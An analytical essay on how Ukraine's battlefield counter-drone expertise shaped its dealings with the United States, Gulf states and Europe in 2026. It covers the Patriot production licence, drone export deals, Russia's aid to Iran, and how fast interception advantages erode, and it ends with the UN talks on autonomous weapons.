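By then American forces had already asked Kyiv for help. Robert Tollast, a drone expert quoted in RUSI's *U.S. turns to Ukraine for drone defense expertise in Iran war* (2026), said that Ukraine had needed a very long time to reach its interception rates, and that nobody could simply buy an equivalent defence. But Trump told Fox News that week, "We don't need their help in drone defence."

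The remark could have been a negotiating tactic, since a buyer who admits to needing something usually pays more for it. But Ukrainian officials told CBS that in private they also felt a "lack of buy-in" from senior people at the Pentagon and the White House, especially after the war with Iran began. That suggests senior officials really were reluctant, while commanders in the region were looking for anything that worked.

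US commanders got much of what they wanted without a drone agreement. In April the US military was using Sky Map, a Ukrainian program, at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, according to Großwald's *U.S. Deploys Ukrainian "Sky Map" Counter-Drone Command-and-Control Platform*. Sky Map, developed by the company behind the Sky Fortress microphone network, combines radar, sound and camera data on one screen and helps crews coordinate their response. Ukrainian soldiers came to the base to train the Americans, who ran the program alongside their own command system and Coyote interceptors.

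Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later told a congressional hearing that American forces had adopted many Ukrainian tactics, and that these had helped to defend Americans in the Middle East. He answered "Yes" when asked whether the tactics had made his forces more effective, DroneXL reports. His testimony is credible because it contradicted his president's public position, but it does not show how much the tactics helped. To measure that, outsiders would need interception rates at the same bases before and after the change.

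Ukrainian technology also reached American forces in drones from an American company. The Pentagon urgently obtained 13,000 Merops interceptor drones and 10,000 Bumblebee reconnaissance and attack drones from Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. ForUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising a CBS report, adds that the drones relied on components from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, Ukrainian warheads and Ukrainian help in connecting them to American radars. At about $15,000 each, the Merops drones alone would cost $195 million, as much as 49 Patriot missiles.

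These purchases presumably earned Ukrainian suppliers some money, but they weakened Kyiv's bargaining position. If the Pentagon can get Ukrainian components and advice through an American company, it has less need to sign an agreement with the Ukrainian government.

### Drones for testing, but not for use

In early May Washington gave Kyiv a draft letter of intent that covered tests and possible contracts for any systems the US selected. The State Department and Ukraine's ambassador, Olha Stefanishyna, also drafted a memorandum on exports and joint ventures. Euromaidan Press' *US wants Ukraine's AI-assisted targeting, GPS-free navigation, and IP to reproduce it* relays a Bloomberg report that, besides finished drones, the Americans were interested in targeting software, navigation without satellites and secure communications, and potentially in the rights to reproduce Ukrainian designs. They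 also insisted on their own tests, although Ukrainian negotiators stressed that the weapons had already proved effective in combat.

The United States and Ukraine signed a statement of intent on 21 July. Raufoglu's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation* reports that it created their first formal framework for cooperation on military drones. American forces can request particular Ukrainian aerial or naval drones to test and evaluate, but not to use in operations, according to iPress.ua (2026). The statement is not a production contract, though it may lead to joint production in the United States.

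The restriction seems odd because Americans in Saudi Arabia had been using Ukrainian software, Sky Map, under attack since April. The most likely explanation is that Sky Map arrived as urgent wartime help, while the July statement was a first step towards regular purchases, which normally begin with tests.

Six Ukrainian companies received permission to export about 100 drones each, according to a source quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine agrees to export drones to US for Pentagon plan, source says*. The drones were for testing in Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition meant to lead to the purchase of more than 200,000 drones by 2027. The test drones equal about 0.3 percent of that total. A drone made jointly by Ukraine's SkyFall and the British company Skycutter won the first round. But the competition is for small attack drones, so even a large order would reward Ukraine's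 skill in attack more than its counter-drone expertise.

On 23 September, CBS News' *Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S* reported that a fuller agreement was ready, which would expand testing and production of Ukrainian technology in the United States. Zelenskyy was prepared to sign it at the UN General Assembly that week, but the timing depended on Washington. Neither government had announced a signing by early December. A secret signing is possible but unlikely, because Kyiv has publicised its other Drone Deals.

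Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed their framework agreements within five weeks of Iran's first attack. Sixteen months after Ukraine's proposal, the United States had still not announced one. It has a large arms industry and was already getting the help it needed most urgently. The delay mainly hurt Ukraine.

### The Patriot licence, from promise to paperwork

Ukraine wanted to build Patriot missiles itself because it could not buy or borrow enough. On 21 June Zelenskyy said that the US administration had responded favourably and that only Trump's personal consent was missing, according to 24 Канал's *Украине нужно личное "ОК" от Трампа для производства ракет Patriot* (2026). Trump gave it publicly on 8 July at the NATO summit in Ankara, where he said beside Zelenskyy that "we'll give them the right to make Patriots", according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will grant Ukraine's request for license*.

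Two days later Zelenskyy announced a political agreement on licences to produce PAC-3 interceptors, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Licenses for production of PAC-3 Patriot interceptors agreed upon by US, Ukraine*. By 15 July the Americans had begun the licensing process with the support of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, according to УНН's *США розпочали процес видачі Україні ліцензій на виробництво ракет Patriot*. Trump then backed away from the offer.

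The two presidents met again in New York on 22 September. Zelenskyy afterwards spoke of "concrete agreements" and quoted Trump as saying he had made "the final decision" to grant the licence (Reck, 2026, *Zelensky says Trump approved Patriot missile production in Ukraine*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth approved it in October. But two sources told a Radio Free Europe correspondent, quoted by 24 Канал, that on 13 November the papers were stuck with Michael Duffey, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons. Murdoch (2026), in *Pentagon stalls Ukraine's license to produce Patriot air defense missiles*, described the licence as still stalled two days later, while American deliveries of finished missiles remained slow.

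At the start of December, Ukraine had a president's promise and the reported consent of two cabinet members, but no licence had been announced. Without one, Lockheed cannot legally share the drawings and production methods. Even with a licence, Ukraine would need a contract with the company, trained workers, a supply of complex parts such as rocket motors and radar seekers, and a factory, which would be an obvious target for Russian missiles.

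Even a successful factory would not solve the shortage quickly. If it reached a tenth of Lockheed's 2025 output, it would make 60 interceptors a year. At two per target, that is enough to fire at 30 ballistic missiles, and Russia fired 27 on 1 August alone.

### Did drone expertise win the licence?

The dates give some support to the idea that Ukraine's expertise helped. Trump promised the licence three months after American forces began to use Sky Map, and the drone statement followed within two weeks. Ukraine had also become more useful to the United States than it was in February 2025, when Trump told Zelenskyy that he did not "have the cards". At least some of this probably helped Ukraine.

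But in public, Zelenskyy argued for the licence on grounds other than drones. On 2 July he said that Europe needed enough capacity of its own to stop Russian ballistic missiles and that Ukrainian production could support American operations when necessary, according to Радіо Свобода's *Зеленський про ліцензії на Patriot*. He also said the discussion with Washington had been going on for a long time. Aviation Week's *Ukraine Calls For License Production Of Patriot Missiles* likewise links the request to Russia's ballistic missile attacks.

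Other countries have received such licences without offering anything comparable. Japan, for example, already builds Patriot missiles under licence, and it had no wartime experience against Shaheds to trade. Zelenskyy said Ukraine could become the third country with such an arrangement, Радіо Свобода reports.

The missile shortage gave Washington a reason to want more factories. American stocks had fallen by about two thirds during the war with Iran, and in early July the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked nearly 40 countries to give up Patriot missiles from their own stocks. But the shortage could also explain the delay. A Pentagon official trying to refill American stocks could reasonably hesitate over a new Ukrainian production line that might compete with American factories for the same scarce parts.

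European money made the plan more attractive. European governments already buy American weapons for Ukraine, and Finland set aside another €40 million for this in June, according to a headline on BlackSeaNews (2026), so Lockheed could expect to be paid for missiles that Kyiv could not afford. Trump also wanted to negotiate an end to the war. Promising a licence let him support Kyiv and put some pressure on Moscow without taking missiles from American stocks, and he could slow the process if the talks required it. This motive fits the way he made the offer, withdrew it and made it again, but no document confirms it.

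These other causes are probably enough to explain the promise. Ukraine's drone expertise may have earned it goodwill and a better hearing, but there is no public evidence that Trump exchanged the licence for access to drone technology. That assessment would change if a clause linking the two came to light, or if there were evidence that Washington had refused the same licence in 2026 to another state with similar needs and European funding but no drones to offer.

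### How Washington keeps control

Under the Arms Export Control Act, a state that buys American weapons must agree not to pass them on without US consent. This is why the Gulf states could not simply trade their Patriots for drones. The same principle covers weapons made abroad from American designs. Ukraine would need American permission to send Ukrainian-made PAC-3s to Poland or Romania, so Zelenskyy's argument that Ukrainian production could help defend Europe depends on Washington approving each transfer.

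The rule can also apply to Ukrainian designs, because a weapon made in the United States generally needs an American licence to leave the country, whoever invented it. General Cherry, which makes the Bullet interceptor drone, agreed in March to produce drones in the United States with Wilcox Industries, and the American company ReconCraft is to build Ukraine's Magura naval drones. Washington could block exports from these factories to Ukraine's own army or to a Gulf customer. Israel accepted a similar limit on Iron Dome in return for American money, and then found no foreign customer for years.

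End-use control applies to weapons that stay with the buyer. The buyer promises to use them only for agreed purposes and to keep their technology secret, and American officials can check. With the Patriot licence, those officials would have to monitor a whole production line in a country at war, and Russian spies would be eager to infiltrate it. Harding (2026) reports in *Trump gives Ukraine green light to build Patriot missiles* that manufacture would take place under "strict US oversight".

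The administration also has to notify Congress of large arms sales and of agreements to make important American weapons abroad, then wait before going ahead. Congress can pass a resolution to block a deal, but the president can veto it, so resolutions rarely stop sales. Members more often influence a sale by objecting early and delaying the formal notice. In Ukraine's case, the November hold-up was inside the Pentagon, before Congress had a formal chance to object.

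With drones, the Pentagon's power comes mostly from its budget. It chooses which models to test and buy, and American law bars it from buying drones with certain Chinese components. Because Ukraine's drone makers rely on Chinese parts, some would have to change suppliers before they could sell in quantity. Each change of supplier and each new round of tests delays them and gives American competitors time to catch up.

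American buyers have another reason to be careful, because the head of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau said many weapons manufacturers, including drone companies, were under investigation for corruption.

### European money and factories

Europe has moved faster, partly because it wants Ukraine to use many of the weapons itself. Germany paid for 15,000 STRILA interceptor drones for Ukraine's National Guard. The Kyiv company WIY Drones makes them with Quantum Systems of Munich, which is investing in WIY and expanding production inside Ukraine. Ukraine flew nearly 10,000 interceptor drone sorties in March. At that rate, the order would last the whole country less than seven weeks, and at February's success rate of 24 percent, it would destroy about 3,600 drones.

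Germany also hosts production for Ukraine. In February Zelenskyy visited Quantum Frontline Industries in Munich, a joint Ukrainian-German company that makes drones for Ukraine's armed forces. Factories in Britain were making Ukrainian drones by May. A plant in western Europe is much safer from Russian missiles than one near Kyiv, though its drones have further to travel to the front.

Ukraine's drone expertise probably changed what European money bought, but it is hard to credit it with the money itself, because Germany had been arming Ukraine since 2022. In 2023 Germany was helping to buy old Gepard guns for Ukraine to use against Shahed drones. In 2026 it could order a weapon for the same job from a Ukrainian company, and a German firm wanted to invest in that company.

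The agreements with other NATO states deal more with knowledge than with equipment. According to BlackSeaNews, Davyd Aloian, then deputy secretary of Ukraine's security council, told the Guardian that experience and access to the whole Ukrainian system mattered more than drones. He hoped to sign agreements with at least seven NATO members by the end of the year. Ukraine's industry was still focused on supplying its own army, so DroneXL (2026) expected any hardware to follow later.

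Latvia and Lithuania had a particular reason to sign early. Russian electronic warfare pushed two long-range Ukrainian drones off course, and they hit an oil depot at Rēzekne in eastern Latvia. The scandal brought down the Latvian government in May. Latvia signed a Drone Deal soon afterwards and announced a joint drone factory in the east of the country. Even though the drones were Ukrainian, Latvians had learned how poorly protected they were, and Ukraine was the obvious country to ask for help.

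Norway signed a Drone Deal in August, together with a declaration on strategic partnership, Радіо Свобода reports. Counting the Netherlands, at least four NATO members have signed one. Some counts are higher because they include looser documents. SOFX, for example, lists Norway among the countries that signed similar agreements in April, before its Drone Deal. The European Union and Ukraine also agreed the terms of a deal on drone production in mid-July, according to DSnews.ua (2026).

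These agreements did more to meet Ukraine's need for money and production capacity than its need for Patriot missiles. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council also expects them to pay for research and reduce the country's dependence on imported components. Poland and Ukraine, for instance, announced in June that they would cooperate on engines for drones and missiles.

### What Ukraine gives up

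Production abroad brings money that Ukraine lacks, but the host government can stop exports in a crisis or give its own army priority. If a NATO country came under attack, Ukraine could not count on the drones from a factory there. Kyiv also gives its own army priority over exports. Livingstone (2026), in *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs*, attributes Kyiv's caution about exports to years of struggling to arm a million soldiers.

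Giving away the designs is harder to reverse. Zelenskyy has set two conditions for easing export restrictions: protection for Ukrainian companies' intellectual property, and enough weapons for Ukraine's own defence. The American interest in reproducing Ukrainian technology conflicts with the first condition unless the United States pays a high price or receives only narrow rights. Ukraine's new export rules require partners to ask before passing a design on, but Kyiv would struggle to punish the United States for breaking them because it needs American missiles too badly to cut off cooperation.

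An invented example shows how having its own factory changes a partner country's bargaining with Ukraine. Suppose Ukrainian drones, updates and instructors prevent $80 million of damage a month in a country that would otherwise have no protection. If Ukraine stopped cooperating, the country would lose $80 million a month. If the country had its own factory and the complete designs, and could prevent $60 million of damage alone, a break would cost it only $20 million in the first month. But if the attacker kept improving and the country's protection fell by $10 million each month without Ukrainian updates, the monthly loss would reach $50 million after three months and the full $80 million after six.

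Ukraine therefore loses most of its immediate leverage when it hands over a design, but it can keep some as long as it knows how to improve that design. There is some evidence that buyers come back for this knowledge. According to Aloian, one Middle Eastern country bought interceptor drones from a Western company that had developed them with Ukrainian manufacturers, and after delivery it repeatedly asked Kyiv how best to use them. Ukraine would do better with a contract that pays for updates and training every year than with a single payment for the design, provided its engineers stay ahead of the partner's.

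## How quickly the advantage wears off

How long Ukraine can charge for its knowledge depends first on Russia, which changes its weapons when too few of them get through. The steepest recorded drop in Ukraine's interception rate was for ballistic missiles, not drones. Ukraine stopped 37 percent of them in August 2025 but only 6 percent in September, although Russia fired fewer, according to Financial Times figures cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025). The Moshe Dayan Center puts the August rate at 34 percent and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung at 44 percent, but the drop is steep by any of these estimates.

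### A collapse, a recovery and another collapse

The rate recovered over the winter but was very low again by autumn 2026. The table's figures for October and November 2025 come from Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XI*, and the December figure comes from Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*. The January figure is from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, and the last figure is from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

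| Period | Ballistic missiles stopped |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 34–44% |
| September 2025 | 6% |
| October 2025 | 15% |
| November 2025 | About 30% |
| December 2025 | About 25% |
| January 2026 | 40% |
| September–November 2026 | About 8% |

A single month's interception rate can mislead, because Ukraine tends to stop either most of the missiles in an attack or none. RUSI's *Iskander* counts 67 interceptions of 179 missiles between June and September 2025. Of the 50 attacks, six account for 52 of the interceptions, and Ukraine stopped nothing in 36. Leaving out one attack, in which it shot down 17 of 27 missiles, would lower the four-month rate from 37 to 33 percent. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries by RUSI's count, so a month's result depends heavily on whether Russia aimed at Kyiv or at a town without a battery.

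The Financial Times attributed the September fall to a change in the flight of Russia's Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles, which now follow a normal path at first, then dive steeply or manoeuvre. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense* calls this plausible because it requires new software but no new hardware. A steeper dive leaves the defenders less time. It also keeps the missile faster, and at a given air density, doubling its speed quadruples the force available for a turn. RUSI doubts that this alone would defeat the PAC-3, which has hit faster targets in tests, but thinks the older Patriot missiles that Ukraine also uses may cope less well. Better decoys are another possibility, though RUSI found no concrete evidence of them.

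The interception rate could have fallen without any improvement in the Russian missile. Russia may have aimed more missiles at places without Patriots, and Ukraine was probably firing one interceptor at each target instead of two or three, as it had before. If one interceptor has a 65 percent chance of success, the middle of the range that Missile Matters gives for the period before the drop, two have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.35²). But Ukraine had been short of interceptors for months by August, as Missile Matters acknowledges, so rationing cannot easily explain a sudden fall in September.

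The second collapse has a simpler cause, a shortage of Patriot missiles. Ukraine stopped 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in the autumn of 2026, and sources told the Financial Times that nearly every missile gets through when Patriot launchers are empty. The newspaper reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 Patriot missiles, some of which European governments had already paid for. NATO says nothing is blocked, according to *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes* (Zoria, 2026), but NATO counts what allies have paid for and received, while Kyiv points to batches that Washington has not cleared. *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the United States has also approved the sale of 500 PAC-3s for $2.1 billion, with deliveries only after 2030.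 The 2026 figures are therefore weak evidence on whether Ukrainian skill has become outdated.

The 2025 figures are more useful. If the new flight path was the main cause, Russia changed its software and undid most of a defence's success within about a month, and Ukraine and its suppliers took two to four months to restore it.

### How fast the drones changed

CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russia's drone programme as a cycle of "weeks rather than years", but several of its dated examples took longer. Ukrainians first found a Shahed-type drone with a mobile-network modem taped to its tail in November 2023, and it took 19 months, until June 2025, for nearly all Shahed-type drones to carry one. Radios that let the drones relay signals for one another spread faster. They first appeared in the summer of 2025 and were in every series by early 2026. Ukraine thus usually had months between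 recovering a new device and facing it in every raid.

Old methods also keep some of their value. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could still neutralise nearly half of the drones in some night attacks, even after three years of improvements to the drones' antennas. Jet engines reduced Ukraine's lead more than better antennas did, and Ukraine needed about two months and a lot of help from F-16s to recover part of that lead.

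### What Iran taught Russia, and what came back

A supplier's knowledge becomes outdated faster if its enemy shares lessons with its customers' enemies. Iran's transfer of drone technology to Russia, the first half of the exchange between them, is beyond serious doubt. Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, CSIS reports, and that autumn a Russian delegation went to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to build them at Alabuga in Tatarstan. The factory at first assembled Iranian parts, but Russian engineers later replaced the navigation, electronics and warhead. A second factory, in Izhevsk, developed its own versions.

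The best physical evidence of a return flow comes from Cyprus. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian drone hit the British air base at Akrotiri. According to a Times report relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian components found in drone that attacked UK airbase in Cyprus* (2026), the drone contained a Russian navigation unit, the Kometa-B, and British military intelligence sent the parts to a laboratory. Ukrainians first found this unit in Russian drones in December. If the identification is right, Russian equipment reached Iran's side before the war started, and within about three months of its first known use in Ukraine.

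That timing fits a British intelligence assessment, reported by the Associated Press, that Russia "almost certainly" gave Iran training and intelligence before the war, including on drones and electronic warfare. The Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, America's top military officer, confirmed that Russia was also helping Iran during the war.

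Reports that Russia is supplying Iran with complete drones depend more on unnamed officials. *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says* (Judah, Foy and colleagues, 2026) reported that the two governments began discussing a delivery soon after the war broke out and expected to complete it by the end of March. One European official told the Associated Press that a shipment was on its way. Another could not confirm any transfer and thought that drones sent by truck would be few and largely symbolic. The Kremlin called the reports false. Lawfare describes footage of Cyrillic writing on drone wreckage in Dubai, but Kyiv Post could not verify the reports of a Russian drone there. According to Long War Journal's *Russia continues to aid Iran in war with US, Ukraine says* (2026), Western analysts believe that two Russian-enhanced Shaheds hit the CIA's station in Riyadh in March.

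The reports of components are more consistent. American officials described shipments across the Caspian Sea in May, according to *Long Overlooked, Caspian Sea Provides Strategic Trade Route to Iran* (Kulish, MacFarquhar and Barnes, 2026). *Russia supplying Iran with drone components, ammunition amid war with US* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that NBC obtained a European government document in August that recorded more than two dozen ships carrying ammunition, drone parts and explosives. The Middle East Institute adds that Russia delivered parts for fibre-optic drones and that Iran passed the technology to allied armed groups. However, its memo relies on press reports, and one of them, an Economist article, is about Russia's plans to aid Iran, which are weaker evidence than deliveries.

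Russia has therefore very probably helped Iran with information and parts, and it probably sent some complete drones. Nobody has shown publicly how many it sent or whether they got through air defences more often than Iran's own. In March Antonio Giustozzi, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Russia sending drones to Iran, western intelligence says* (2026), said of the Iranians, "They don't need more drones. They need better drones." Six months later Tehran was asking for Russia's newest models, which have thermal cameras and AI-based target recognition, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Israel National News' *Iran turns to Russia for upgraded drones against Israel, US* (2026). The request suggests that Iran had few or none of these models.

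This exchange makes older knowledge less useful in the Gulf, but it also gives Gulf states a reason to buy from Ukraine. Ukraine usually faces each Russian improvement first, and it had about three months to study the Kometa-B before one turned up in Cyprus. Gulf states cannot get the same warning from an American test range or from Israel's experience with older Iranian drones. Kyiv has an interest in making this argument, so Zelenskyy's claims about Russian help to Iran deserve some caution, but the Cyprus find supports the argument independently of those claims.

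### Competitors

The table compares Ukraine's interceptor drones with some cheap alternatives.

| System | Price | Record | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting and P1-Sun (Ukraine) | $1,000–2,500 at home; perhaps $4,000 abroad | Thousands of drones destroyed; nationally, about one per four sorties | Reported sales to a Saudi company and the Emirates |
| Merops (United States) | About $15,000 | Up to 95% hits in tests | 13,000 for the Pentagon |
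| LOCUST laser (United States) | No unit price | No Gulf results published | $405 million from an unnamed Middle Eastern state |
| Atreyd (France) | "Low-cost", no figure | Sent to Ukraine in November 2025 | No Gulf order announced |
| Iron Beam (Israel) | $2–4 a shot, plus the laser | Sent to the Emirates in 2026; results not public | No Gulf purchase announced |

The Merops, the Sting's closest competitor, is seven times the price, but the gap could shrink to less than twofold once misses are counted. Stings cost Ukraine about $8,800 per drone destroyed, and the Merops would cost $15,800 if it did as well in combat as in its best tests. If a Gulf buyer pays $4,000 for a Sting, its cost per drone destroyed rises to $16,700 and the advantage disappears. This comparison favors the Merops, because it sets the best test result against an average from combat, but Kyiv still cannot count on price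 alone to keep its customers.

Welsch reports that Atreyd's system would let one pilot control 100 small drones with the help of AI. If it works, buyers would need fewer trained pilots, which are one of the things Ukraine has to sell.

China and Turkey, which Gulf governments have considered for joint production, have large drone industries, but neither has had to defend its own cities against mass Shahed raids. China has at least studied the weapon, since it showed its own copy at a 2024 air show, according to CSIS. Chinese factories could probably undercut everyone on price. Gulf states with American radars and missiles would probably have trouble connecting Chinese equipment to them, and Washington would object if they tried.

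Several competitors, including Germany's Tytan and the company behind Merops, learned from Ukraine. If they succeed, they will spread Ukrainian experience but weaken Kyiv's control over it. A Gulf government could buy much of that experience from a Western company without having to discuss Patriot missiles.

Customers can also become less dependent by learning the work themselves. Taras Tymochko of Come Back Alive told Balmforth and Hunder in March that some Gulf states could form their own interceptor units "within a few months" and show results a little later. Ukraine had needed longer because it had nobody to teach it. If Tymochko is right, Kyiv had less than a year to sell basic training to its first Gulf customers, and its export rules took up more than four months of that. Anastasiia Mishkina, who runs an association of nearly 100 Ukrainian defence companies, warned at the time that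 foreign buyers would not wait.

### Parts from China

Ukraine's lead in equipment also depends on China, which supplies many of its motors, chips and batteries. The exact Chinese share depends on whether it is measured by number of parts or by value. It is also hard to define, because a motor assembled in Ukraine may still contain Chinese magnets.

Beijing has restricted exports of some drones and drone parts since September 2023, saying it wants to keep them out of military use. The restrictions have not stopped production in Russia or Ukraine. CSIS lists Chinese engines, antennas, modems, radios and cameras on Russian drones, many of which first appeared after that date. Ukraine greatly increased its output of interceptor drones while the restrictions were in place. Ukrainian manufacturers may still have paid more or waited longer for parts, and they would have trouble replacing their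 Chinese suppliers quickly if Beijing enforced a complete ban.

Russia is also vulnerable if China restricts exports of drone parts, though it has kept alternatives for at least one important part. Its factory at Alabuga imported Chinese antennas, while the one in Izhevsk relied more on Russian models. Ukrainian firms that replace Chinese parts to qualify for American orders will also be less vulnerable to Chinese restrictions, but their drones will probably cost more.

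Making Ukrainian designs in the Gulf would not remove the dependence on Chinese parts, since a Saudi factory would probably need the same ones. But the factory might get them more easily, because China has good relations with Saudi Arabia and little reason to fear how the kingdom would use them. In that case, a Chinese ban on selling parts to Ukraine would push production towards Ukraine's customers. The ban would threaten Ukraine's equipment sales much more than its training or advice, which need few parts.

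### Does fast change help the supplier?

The evidence so far suggests that an advantage in counter-drone defence is short-lived, but Boris Sharov of the Moshe Dayan Center argues that Ukraine's will last because Russia's constant changes force it to keep adapting. He argues that this continual adaptation makes Ukraine's experience valuable to partners. Ukrainian firms test their products in combat, which no Gulf supplier can do to the same extent. On this view a buyer needs a continuing relationship, because its equipment and training will soon be out of date. Zelenskyy made a related point to Balmforth and Hunder, describing expertise as "a skill, a strategy, a system" in which the drone is only one part.

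An invented example shows when Sharov's argument works. Suppose a fully updated defence stops 90 percent of drones. Each month without an update, it loses 5 percent of its remaining effectiveness if attackers adapt quickly, or 1 percent if they adapt slowly.

| Months behind the latest attack drones | Drones stopped, slow change | Drones stopped, fast change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 89% | 86% |
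| 6 | 85% | 66% |
| 12 | 80% | 49% |

When change is fast, a buyer that goes a year without updates loses almost half of its protection, so it has a good reason to keep paying. A competitor six months behind also has much less to offer than it would if change were slow. But a competitor only one month behind is nearly as good as Ukraine whether change is fast or slow. Fast change therefore protects Ukraine's advantage over a company that tests on a range at home, but hardly protects its advantage over one whose drones fly in Ukraine every week.

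The disagreement is thus about who gets fresh combat data, which the Ukrainian government partly controls. It can keep foreign companies out to preserve its lead, or let them in to get the money and factories it needs. So far it has let many in. That makes sense because a country at war needs better weapons this winter more than a strong bargaining position in five years, but it shortens the period in which Kyiv is the only good source of advice.

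Experience can also be a poor guide to the next threat. Ukrainian manufacturers' first interceptor drones for jet-powered targets failed in combat. A buyer that had paid for updates would have received the wrong ones for several months. That buyer would still have learned of the failure sooner than one without access to Ukraine, which is probably the strongest point in Sharov's favour.

Fast change probably sustains demand for Ukrainian knowledge, but some of the money spent on it will go to Western companies that learned in Ukraine.

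### What would decide it

Contracts would be the easiest evidence to find. If Gulf states pay Ukraine every year for software, data and instructors, and renew at the same price or a higher one, the knowledge is holding its value. A large order for drones would show much less, because a buyer can store them and buy nothing more. Sharov suggests watching whether the Gulf memoranda become binding, financed contracts, whether Gulf states transfer PAC-3s, and whether Washington tolerates such transfers and a Ukrainian competitor. These are good tests of the partnership as a whole, but a single purchase could satisfy all of them. The framework agreements last until 2036, so renewals of the contracts under them would provide earlier evidence. The first reported deliveries to the Emirates were in April 2026, and a yearly contract signed then would come up for renewal in spring 2027.

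Results from after the Ukrainian crews leave would be even better evidence. If Tymochko is right, local units will stop about as many drones six months after the crews leave as they did with their help. If Sharov is right, the units' results will get worse as Iran's drones improve, then recover after an update. A fair comparison would need the same type of drone at similar sites, some with Ukrainians and some without. National totals would be misleading because Iran's rate of fire and choice of targets have changed so much since March. Gulf governments and the US military could make this comparison from their own records, but they have little reason to publish it, since Iran could use it to identify the weakest sites.

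A Gulf state's purchases from Ukraine's competitors also show how much of the advantage is left. If the state replaces Stings with Merops drones but keeps its Ukrainian instructors, it has found the hardware easier to replace than the skill. If it replaces both and its results hold up, Ukraine has lost its advantage.

### If the fighting in Ukraine stops

A ceasefire would make Ukrainian expertise easier to buy at first. Ukraine says that it could make 2,000 interceptor drones a day with enough funding and that it needs only half of them for the war. Its own needs would fall further in peacetime, and commanders could spare experienced crews to teach abroad. Ihor Fedirko, who heads a Ukrainian manufacturers' association, told Balmforth and Hunder that annual arms exports might reach $10 billion within five years in the best case, compared with about $2 billion in 2026.

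But the knowledge would then start to go out of date. Ukraine stays ahead by recording nightly raids, studying failed interceptions and practising constantly, and no exercise can fully replace that experience. Many volunteers in its gun crews would return to their ordinary jobs, and engineers could take better-paid work with foreign competitors. Ukraine could slow the loss by keeping some crews on full-time pay, preserving its combat recordings and training against its own copies of new Russian drones, but a government rebuilding its cities may prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

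A ceasefire would also stop Russia from testing its drones against Ukrainian defences every night, so the drones might improve more slowly. Ukraine could then keep most of its lead over other defenders for some time, because they would have fewer new threats to learn from. That lead would be less secure if Russia kept developing drones through Iran. An American official told the Associated Press that every weapon Moscow sends to Tehran is one it cannot fire at Ukraine. A ceasefire would remove that constraint, and the Gulf states might face more Russian drones just as Ukraine stopped facing them.

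Ukrainian crews in the Gulf would then have new attacks to learn from, if their hosts let them stay and share the data. Ukraine's export rules require its partners to report improvements. This requirement mainly protects Ukrainian designs in wartime, but after a ceasefire the reports could become one of Kyiv's few sources of fresh combat experience. A Gulf state that supplied this data could reasonably ask for a lower price in return.

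## The UN talks on autonomous weapons up to November 2026

While Ukraine's engineers were automating more of the work of drone interception, diplomats in Geneva were debating whether international law should limit such automation. They meet under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to discuss autonomous weapon systems, broadly those that select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

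### How one state can stop a treaty

The main CCW treaty consists mostly of procedures, and its five attached protocols deal with particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons would normally be added as a sixth protocol.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). If each party independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. Governments do not decide independently, and most dislike objecting alone, but a determined one can do so despite the embarrassment.

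In 2003, the parties to the convention agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. It is therefore slightly too harsh to say that the convention has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, as a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) does.

A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so Russia could let others adopt one and stay out. But it still has a reason to object, because a protocol would give other governments a standard by which to judge Russian weapons and might discourage companies from supplying parts for them. Since the convention's members decide by consensus, any one of them can stop the others from using it to make a rule among themselves.

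### Twelve years of preparation

The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Their 2016 review conference set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2018 the United States and Russia blocked formal talks on a ban, as Politico's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018) reported. The next review conference, in December 2021, failed after opposition from the same two countries, according to Amnesty International UK. The parties agreed only to continue discussions.

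According to the Government of the Netherlands, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave its group of governmental experts (GGE) a more specific task in November 2023 and, for the first time, three years to do it. The group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument that would be. Its Dutch chair drafted a text and kept revising it. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Reaching Critical Will reports that the convention's annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

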